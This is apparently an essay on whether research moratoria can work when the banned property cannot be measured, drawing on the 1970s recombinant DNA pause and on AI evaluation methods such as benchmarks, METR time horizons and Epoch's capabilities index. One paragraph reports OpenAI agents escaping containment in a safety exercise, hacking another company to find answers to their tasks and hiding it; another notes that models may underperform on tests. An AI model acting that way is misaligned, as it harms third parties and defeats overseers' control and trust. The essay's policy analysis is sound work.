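# Can a research moratorium work when the prohibited property cannot be measured?

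## What a research moratorium has to settle

A research moratorium, or pause, stops a defined kind of research and is meant to end, either on a set date or when some condition is met. The word "moratorium" also covers suspensions of other activities. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) examines twelve moratoria, including those on nuclear tests, commercial whaling, recombinant DNA research and human cloning.

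An inspector enforcing a whaling moratorium can recognise a dead whale. Several recently proposed moratoriums are harder to apply because no accepted test can detect the property they prohibit (superintelligence, a dangerous capability or machine consciousness).

### Bans, licences and slowdowns

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no intended end. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an article on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, distinguishes the two by purpose as well as length. People ban an activity because they think it is wrong or unacceptably risky, and they adopt a moratorium to learn more about the risks or to allow time to negotiate an agreement. Under a licensing rule, the activity continues, but each project first needs an authority's approval.

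All three have existed at the same time for germ line gene therapy, the alteration of DNA that a patient's children will inherit. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan compared national rules in a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission (Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*). Germany had made the practice a crime. Britain had put embryo research under a licensing authority that had no power to license changes to the germ line. In the United States, the committee that reviewed gene experiments announced that it "will not at present entertain" such proposals, which left it free to change its policy without a new law.

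A rule's name does not reliably show whether it is a moratorium or a ban. Cook-Deegan wrote that some moratoria are really "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The US Congress's stops on federal money for embryo and fetal research looked temporary only because funding laws expire; their backers wanted them to last. In the debate on heritable genome editing, by contrast, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis noticed that many people who accept a temporary prohibition are reluctant to call it a moratorium. Baylis described them as "spooked by the m-word".

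A slowdown lets the work continue at a lower rate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also disclosed in that essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reposted that passage under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was a pause for one company's next model, but only a slight slowdown for AI research as a whole.

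One law can also combine several types. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which is a licensing rule (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

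### Four things to settle

Herzog and Parson argue that a moratorium must specify its scope, the actors who adopt it or fall under it, and the conditions that end it. The actors matter mostly for compliance. When the prohibited property is hard to measure, the moratorium must also specify who decides doubtful cases.

A moratorium's scope is the set of acts, inputs or results it forbids. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering and found that they differed widely in scope. Some separated research from deployment by the measured scale of an experiment. Others went by its purpose, but gave little guidance on how to tell a study meant to inform from one meant to build a working capability. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), first forbids a result: no party may develop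 or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". That wording covers every method, but a laboratory cannot know beforehand which experiment would breach it. The same article also restricts AI chips, which can be counted. Only parties to the treaty could own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

However carefully a moratorium is worded, someone will propose work that its drafters did not foresee. In 1995 researchers proposed a way for women with mitochondrial disease to have healthy children. Mitochondria are small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own and pass from mother to child. A doctor would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Her daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the change was heritable even though it involved no gene splicing. Cook-Deegan judged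 the technique very likely a crime in Germany and possibly exempt in Denmark. In the United States it fell outside the committee's review because it involved no recombinant DNA. He doubted that the bans would prevent any harm in this case. Instead of a precise legal definition, he proposed a standing body that would review a broad range of work case by case. A moratorium without such a body still needs someone to decide whether it covers unforeseen work, and a rule on whether that work stops until the decision is made.

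A moratorium has to settle who must comply and what happens if they don't. Herzog and Parson observe that a group that binds itself usually has only moral pressure to enforce the pause, while an outside authority may control money or law. But that authority may not reach all the research. When the US government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, the work moved to private clinics. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Sanders and Casar propose heavier penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. Penalties this severe depend on verification, the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules.

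A moratorium can end after a fixed period, on an outside event or by a vote, but sometimes none of these fits. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission recommended a moratorium on large-scale sunlight reflection and asked only for enough knowledge and adequate governance before anyone lifted it. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defended this vagueness, arguing that nobody could codify the specific conditions in advance. That may well be right, but SRM360 warns that a moratorium whose ending conditions are undefined or impossibly demanding can become a ban in practice, even if nobody intended one.

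### Frontier AI and how developers make it

The newest proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces them. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). A statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei's first essay followed on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should slow, according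 to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Others want more than a slower pace. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, begged developers to halt altogether, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research at once and using the time to negotiate with China.

Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, a program with a vast number of adjustable values repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the values to reduce the errors. The remaining error is called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the values again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a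 person, a simple program or another model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and some rules set a threshold in FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models.

Developers choose a model's training text, tasks and amount of compute, but they have to test the model to find out what it can do. An outsider with access could therefore count the chips and estimate the number of operations before training starts, but could measure the model's abilities only once there is a model to test, and only the abilities someone thought to test for. A finished model's abilities can also change after testing, because users can give it new tools or run many copies of it together.

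### Four ways a property escapes measurement

"Unmeasurable" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

Sometimes people don't agree on what the prohibited property is. Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences at all, is the clearest example, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on research that risks creating it artificially. Superintelligence is another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a possible moratorium, defines it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, but notes that no agreed definition exists. Sanders and Casar's bill requires only that a system can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. This is a far lower bar, and a prosecutor could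 argue that models already on sale in 2026 meet it. In September 2026 the White House issued an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI in general across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

Better instruments cannot settle this kind of disagreement, because checking an instrument requires agreed examples of what it is meant to measure. Cook-Deegan saw a similar contrast in biology between the hazards of recombinant DNA, which experiments could address, and the fight over fetal research, which was about the moral standing of the fetus and which Congress never resolved. Someone with authority has to choose a definition and defend it as a choice, or write the rule without the contested word.

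A dangerous capability is usually easier to define. Lawmakers could forbid, for instance, any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. But they lack a test that has been shown to track the real ability. No responsible evaluator will run the full trial, so evaluators test harmless pieces of the task and infer the rest. They can therefore miss a capability that is present (a false negative) or report one that is absent (a false positive). Research can improve the tests, given money and time. Until they are good enough, a cautious rule can leave a margin by restricting models that score somewhat below the danger level.

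Other properties can be detected only after they exist or have done harm. In 2026, during a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Even a perfect test of the finished system would come too late for a danger like that, so the rule has to restrict an earlier step, by limiting how large a system anyone may train or what it may connect to while people study it. Small incidents do serve as warnings, as this one did for Amodei, but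 lawmakers who wait for them are relying on the first one being small.

Finally, the property may be measurable, but the party holding the evidence may keep it hidden. In the cloning debate of 2001, the Los Angeles Times' *Stop, Think, but Don't Ban Cloning* pointed out that doctor-patient privacy would hide a cloned pregnancy. No laboratory technique removes that obstacle, but access to the evidence helps, backed by protection for insiders who report violations. Amodei's version for AI is the "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. Such an evaluator could discover a concealed training run but, even with access to every file, could not tell whether the model was conscious.

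### The sceptic's question

A rule against something undetectable is hard to obey or enforce. Researchers who cannot tell whether an experiment will produce the property can avoid it only by giving up all nearby research. Inspectors have nothing to look for, and courts have no evidence on which to convict. The burden also falls on the wrong people. Just Security warned that a possible moratorium on sunlight reflection might constrain only those already inclined to behave responsibly. The worry is greater between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports critics' argument that each country would have an incentive to defect even if all would be better off with a shared pause, and notes that the means to verify an AI agreement are lacking. If nobody can detect the property, it is also unclear how anyone would know that the danger had passed and the moratorium could end.

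The first reply is that many working rules restrict a proxy, an observable stand-in for the prohibited property. Police enforce a limit on blood alcohol because exceeding it is easier to prove than impaired driving. The Los Angeles Times piece used this reasoning to argue that an effective ban on cloned babies would require a halt to making cloned embryos for any purpose, since that step comes before the pregnancy, which nobody could police. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, applies the same reasoning to AI. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. A draft from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a data centre by its buildings, equipment and server racks, so identifying one would not require a theory of intelligence.

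The reply answers the sceptic's objections about obedience and enforcement, but the proxy still doesn't match the prohibited property. A halt on new data centres would block some that would only have run harmless services, while companies could go on training more capable models in existing centres.

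## A complete case: the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 to 1976

Molecular biologists also relied on proxies in 1974, when they asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments whose danger nobody had measured. Within a year most of that work could resume under safety rules, which the US government later adopted and then loosened.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by using enzymes to cut DNA from two sources and then joining the pieces. One piece is often a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies when it divides and can sometimes pass to other bacteria. A gene spliced into a plasmid therefore multiplies along with the bacteria that carry it.

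In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew whether it could do the same in people. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules for the field, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg abandoned the experiment a few months after the call (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

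In June 1973, speakers at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids reported that biologists could now join DNA from almost any two sources. A majority of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned the Academy of "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and suggested a study committee. The Academy set one up under Berg. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that he was "really shocked".

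### The letter of July 1974

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the construction of new self-copying plasmids that might carry genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacterial strains that did not already have them. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.
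- Type 2 was the linking of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to self-copying DNA such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

The committee was more lenient about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It asked scientists to weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop.

A researcher could usually tell from the plan of an experiment whether the letter covered it, because that depended on where the DNA came from, what would carry it and which genes the receiving strain already had. She did not have to know whether the result could make anyone ill, which nobody knew in 1974. The committee admitted its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". These criteria were clear but matched the possible danger poorly. Type 2 included animal viruses with no known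 link to disease, while the committee left the use of animal DNA that might contain tumour-virus sequences to each scientist's judgement.

The letter set no end date. Scientists were to hold off until they had evaluated the hazards better *or* developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory body and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

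### Asilomar: containment in place of a pause

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 150 participants from 15 countries. They still could not say how dangerous the experiments were. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that evaluating the hazards had "proved to be extremely difficult". But the participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind adequate barriers. In effect, they relied on the second of the letter's two conditions for ending the pause. If the first had been the only condition, the pause might have lasted for years.

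Under the new principle, containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and wanted protection to be stricter at the start than later. They defined four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Main physical precautions | Example of work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
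| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for procedures that create aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Putting animal-virus DNA into weakened bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to another useful antibiotic |

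The organisers considered biological barriers even more important. Researchers would use bacteria too fragile to survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses able to grow only in specified hosts. The organisers expected these hosts to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them. Several were still being developed, so some virologists now had permission for experiments they could not yet carry out.

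A few experiments remained off limits. The organisers ruled out cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

Graded containment still required guessing the risk, but it reduced the harm from overestimating it. A laboratory that overestimated the danger of an experiment lost time and money on precautions but could still do the experiment, which a pause would have prevented. Underestimates could still be dangerous, so the organisers told each investigator to consider whether an experiment needed more protection than its category suggested.

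### The NIH guidelines and the committee behind them

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar. It spent most of 1975 turning the summary statement into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in mid-1976 after a public meeting. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, while scientists in a P4 laboratory worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. There were also three levels of biological containment. At EK1, researchers used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with specified plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, they weakened K-12 further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. The guidelines assigned each kind of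 permitted experiment a physical and a biological level, and listed the prohibited experiments.

Committees at each university reviewed local projects, and the advisory committee ruled on hard cases, including whether a newly weakened strain qualified for a higher biological containment level. Although the advisory committee could not measure the danger of an experiment that nobody had done, it could require data on how well the strain survived outside laboratory conditions and approve or reject the strain on that basis.

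All 14 original members of the committee were scientists. In 1976, at the committee's own suggestion, a professor of government and a bioethicist joined. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, public health and the environment. From then on, anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the committee heard comments in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. The 1974 letter had included no such procedure for unforeseen experiments.

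### The dispute in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story and called hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) recounts that he asked there whether it would be safer to do such work in an isolated place than in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city council called its own moratorium. Talbot describes a six-month moratorium on only P3 and P4 research, while Scheffler describes a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work.

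The council also appointed a review board of residents, among them a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Scheffler reports that their standard was safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard was impossible to meet for a hazard that nobody could measure. Yet in January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council agreed in February and banned P4 work.

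Some of the research moved elsewhere. Harvard's biologists looked for bench space at MIT, Cold Spring Harbor and further afield until the university finished its laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, did important gene-cloning work at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that Cambridge prohibited research that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's health commissioner was unmoved and suggested that a lack of sufficiently safe organisms was a reason to create them.

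### Testing the danger and relaxing the rules

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH cited the workshop and other scientific meetings when it revised the guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some classes altogether.

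Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the best-known direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. Their team inserted polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli*, the kind of experiment Type 2 had covered. They then gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected with polyoma.

A negative result like this means little if the test could not have detected an infection, so the team also measured what the viral DNA did without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice, but that injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was typically enough. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the same DNA stayed healthy. The method could therefore detect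 active viral DNA. Swallowing the DNA was also far less dangerous than having it injected, which mattered because the original worry was about a gut bacterium.

The historian Susan Wright is sceptical of how scientists chose and presented these tests. Grist quotes a planning meeting transcript in which one participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but take them "in the wrong direction" politically. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the same article, some animals given the weakened bacteria developed tumours, yet the NIH called the research "perfectly safe" at a press conference in 1979. Grist's account is hostile, but its criticism of that phrase is fair. The tests used one mouse virus in a few weakened hosts, so they could answer a narrow question about infection but could not show that every recombinant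 organism was harmless.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines without waiting for a full programme of tests. It proposed its formal plan for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after the first major relaxation. It relied heavily on expert opinion and experience without incident, though new experiments supported some later changes. It went on revising the guidelines about every three months. Talbot, himself an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

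### Who complied, and why

Many scientists protested against the 1974 letter, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter did not provide for inspections, so that judgement rests on the absence of known breaches. It also leaves out secret work. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had started FERMENT, a biological weapons programme using recombinant DNA, before Asilomar. Whether its scientists performed any of the deferred experiments during those months is unclear, but an appeal published in scientific journals was unlikely to stop them.

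For scientists who published their work, complying was fairly easy. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, points out that only a handful of laboratories could do this research in 1975. Their leaders had signed the letter and would notice a colleague's forbidden result, and the promised meeting was only seven months away. Because the request was worldwide, nobody who complied expected to fall behind a rival. That changed quickly once a halt applied to a single city, as the complaints from Cambridge show.

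Public money helped, especially after 1976. Basic biology depended on it, as Fredrickson explains, and institutions that received NIH funding had to follow the guidelines. But in early 1977 Axel Ullrich and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had inadvertently broken the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene in a carrier that had only provisional approval.

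Companies were outside this arrangement. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, and the NIH could offer firms only voluntary registration. Scheffler estimates that commercial uses soon made up 95% or more of all work with the technique. Local rules filled part of the gap, sometimes with the industry's support. When the biotechnology firm Biogen asked about moving to Cambridge in 1980, it emerged that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen helped to write a new one, because it preferred strict but stable rules to the uncertainty of neighbouring towns. In 1982 one of its technicians nevertheless poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink.

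Companies develop frontier AI largely with private money, so a government that wants them to pause cannot simply attach conditions to research grants, as the NIH did. Biogen's example suggests that companies may accept fixed rules for the sake of predictability, although the rules Biogen accepted let it proceed with its work.

### What Asilomar left out

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three rival accounts of Asilomar. In the first, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In the second, they disrupted their own work for nothing. In the third, an elite served its own interests by keeping regulators out.

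Good evidence supports parts of the third account. According to Cobb, Berg appears to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group that wanted the public involved, sent a document but no representative; one member thought that a lone critic among 150 scientists would have been "a set-up". Two signatories of the 1974 letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, applied for a patent on the technique that same year. David Hogness, who was inserting fruit-fly genes into bacteria, led the subcommittee that drafted the NIH guidelines. Time reported that this angered opponents of the research.

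The signatories did not always act leniently out of self-interest, since they delayed their own experiments. In Cambridge, a board of residents with no stake in the research accepted most of the same rules, which is the strongest evidence that the signatories had not simply skewed them in their own favour. However, the board was working from a framework that scientists had designed.

The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore opened the conference by calling recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", then excluded biological warfare from discussion. A working group had asked for an international treaty against building altered microbes for military use. The organisers left that request out of the final statement, and Baltimore explained that participants disagreed on whether the issue was a practical one or a philosophical one about free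 inquiry. Including the request might have changed little, since the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme even after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference. But rules on air locks and fragile bacteria protect mainly against accidents and do almost nothing to stop people who intend harm.

The conference also set aside the question of whether anyone should alter human genes. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends". Leaving it out made the pause easier to end, because no experiment could have settled which uses of genetic engineering were right.

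In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with weapons and AI on the programme. They published 27 "entreaties", each endorsed by at least a tenth of the participants, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025), but issued no joint statement. One entreaty condemns biological weapons. Another, on AI in biology, proposes "data access levels" modelled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the first conference. Riskier models would come with tighter access, though according to the entreaty, tiers alone would not be enough.

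The participants discussed an example, the AI model Evo 2, which was trained on genomes. Its developers left out the sequences of known viruses that infect people to try to make the model safe by design, much as biologists had made K-12 too weak to survive outdoors. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online. Nobody repairs a weakened bacterium that escapes into a sewer, but a published model can reach any number of people with the skill and motive to undo its safeguards. Developers who keep a model on their own servers avoid that problem, which makes their position closer to that of a P4 laboratory. But they still need barriers that work against a system able to search for weaknesses in them, which the designers of P4 laboratories never had to consider.

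## Checking what can be measured in an AI model

A body overseeing a pause on frontier AI would want evidence about models before it chose a proxy or ruled on a case, just as the NIH committee wanted survival data on weakened bacteria. Evaluators can give it test scores, estimates of the longest task a model can complete, and indices that combine many tests. Since November 2026 it could also use pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for shared limits.

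### Capability tests

Most capability tests are benchmarks, which are informative only while models still fail a good part of them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, stopped being informative within five years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers cannot score far above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

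Two models of very different ability can get almost the same score on a test if both get nearly everything right. This is a serious problem for safety decisions, because companies usually argue that a model is safe by pointing to what it cannot do. Failure on a well-chosen test supports that argument, but a model with a near-perfect score may be able to do far more than the test measures. As models reach the top of one test after another, evaluators lose their evidence of inability without gaining any direct evidence of danger.

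Evaluators can write harder tests, but these are slow and expensive to build. If a test had 50 tasks that each took an expert 32 hours, and two experts attempted every task for comparison, their attempts alone would take 3,200 hours. By the time the test is ready, models may be too capable for it to measure their limits. A model may also underperform when tested, so even a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

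### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing people on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure for a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

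P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon".

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. On tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

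METR finds a model's horizon by looking for the task length at which it begins to fail about half the time, so the method needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, the best models rarely failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, added that the human times for many of the longest tasks were guessed, not measured. If a law had forbidden models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Claude Opus 4.6 was legal. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

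The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a model listed at 10 hours might really belong anywhere from about 4 to 23. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

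The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbed steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who allowed horizons to grow by a fixed percentage a year would permit much more progress in some years than in others.

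### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The team tested abilities that matter for automating AI research, but only in public models, so the results do not cover stronger systems that companies keep for their own use.

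According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR still measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and added tasks far longer than those in the original suite. The article reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months. At that rate, the possible 2.3-fold error in human times equals about five months of progress.

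METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can grade, and the models did much worse on these. In one, they had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results, but said a fuller understanding needed much more work.

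Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this gap, because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Automatic checking also makes these tasks easy to test. Evaluators can therefore best measure the skills that developers find easiest to improve, and are worst at measuring judgement, such as choosing a research direction. A moratorium on AI that can take over AI research would depend on measuring both. Evidence from inside a company does not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

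### Combining many tests

When a model has outgrown one test, another may still be hard enough to separate it from its rivals. Epoch AI, a research group, joins many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, describes the method behind it as item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. In its usual form, the method predicts:

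score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Because abilities and difficulties are on the same scale, not every model has to take every test. Anthropic uses its own version of the index.

An index stays useful for longer than a single test, but it needs benchmarks that the best models still fail. If a model scores almost perfectly on all of them, a much higher *C* would fit the results nearly as well, so the index gives little information about how good the model is. The margins of error are already wide. In a table that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. A limit of 153 would have fallen between the two estimates, but both intervals include 153, so either model's true score could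 have been above or below the limit.

A single number also averages over skills, so a general index would not flag a model that had an ordinary total but was unusually good at virology. The index's points also don't correspond to any known amount of danger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR also reports that models do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole.

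Measurements of the speed of progress are more reliable. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The accelerations differ in size, but they occurred within about six months of each other. Together with ErnestScribbler's result on doubling times, this suggests that current instruments could show whether progress had slowed under a pacing agreement. They are much less suited to a moratorium that forbids any model above a certain level.

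### What an imperfect test would do to a rule

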